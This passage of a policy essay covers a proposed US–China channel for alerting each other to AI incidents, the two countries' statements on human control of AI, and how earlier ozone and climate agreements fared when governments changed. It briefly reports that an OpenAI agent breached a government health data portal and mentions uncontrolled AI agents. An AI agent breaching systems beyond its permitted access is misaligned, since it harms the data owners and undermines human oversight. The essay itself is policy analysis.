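*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. That was the day before the UN panel's brief, so the brief cannot have prompted the proposal. Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

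Five days later both governments announced the channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Arab48 describes the arrangement as the first announced framework for the two countries to communicate directly about such incidents.

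Officials had seen the problem for themselves in the attack on Hugging Face. Australia also said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. An intrusion into a government's own systems is harder to dismiss than a report about laboratory tests. But some of the groundwork may predate these incidents, since Trump and Xi had also met in Beijing in May. The AI reports, which had described agents and their risks for more than a year, may also have helped officials understand what had happened, though the public record does not show whether they did.

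The common text also mentions risks without naming any, so it does not show that the two governments accept the same finding. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for keeping it under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

By November the two positions were somewhat closer. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this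 alongside Xinhua's account, in which Xi asked for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The quoted Xinhua passage does not mention a military agreement. The same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we have to be very careful" with AI's "bad elements", but he rejected any "globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

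The incidents prompted the two governments to act faster than any report had, but did not show them what to do next. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other. A joint assessment could help them set that threshold, because neither side is likely to accept the other's definition without question.

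### Which understandings survived a change of government

The shared understanding on ozone survived the breakup of the Soviet Union, which had signed the Montreal Protocol. Russia took over the Soviet obligations after the breakup in December 1991. It missed the deadline for ending CFC use, but it did not dispute the reason for the deadline. It told the other parties in 1995 that it could not finish on time, and it stopped production in 2000 with foreign money.

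US presidents of both parties kept to the treaty. In 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to approve the Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of substitutes that warm the climate. Trump ordered the country out of the climate convention in January 2026 but kept it in the ozone treaties.

The fact that the United States stayed in the ozone treaty does not show that every American government believed the ozone science more firmly than the climate science. By the time a sceptical president could have left the treaty, American companies had stopped making CFCs and were selling the replacements. Leaving would have gained them little, and the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. Understanding the risk had led governments to act, and that action may have done as much to preserve the understanding.

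Official American views on climate have changed repeatedly. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, though his government continued to approve IPCC summaries. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, relying heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies. The government had thus officially accepted the science in a finding with legal force, but in 2025 the agency moved to revoke it. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left it under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. Australia ratified Kyoto within days of a new government taking office in 2007, and Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011 under a prime minister who had not negotiated it.

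The record for AI is short. Britain changed government in July 2024 and kept supporting the International AI Safety Report. Germany, Canada and South Korea also changed leaders between the first two full editions and stayed on the panel. The United States left the panel, but its officials now talk about uncontrolled agents and human control in terms similar to those governments used at Bletchley. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent says Trump has since agreed to something broader.

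No treaty supports either promise. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The agreement between the two governments contains no scientific finding, so a future president could stop using the incident channel without rejecting one.
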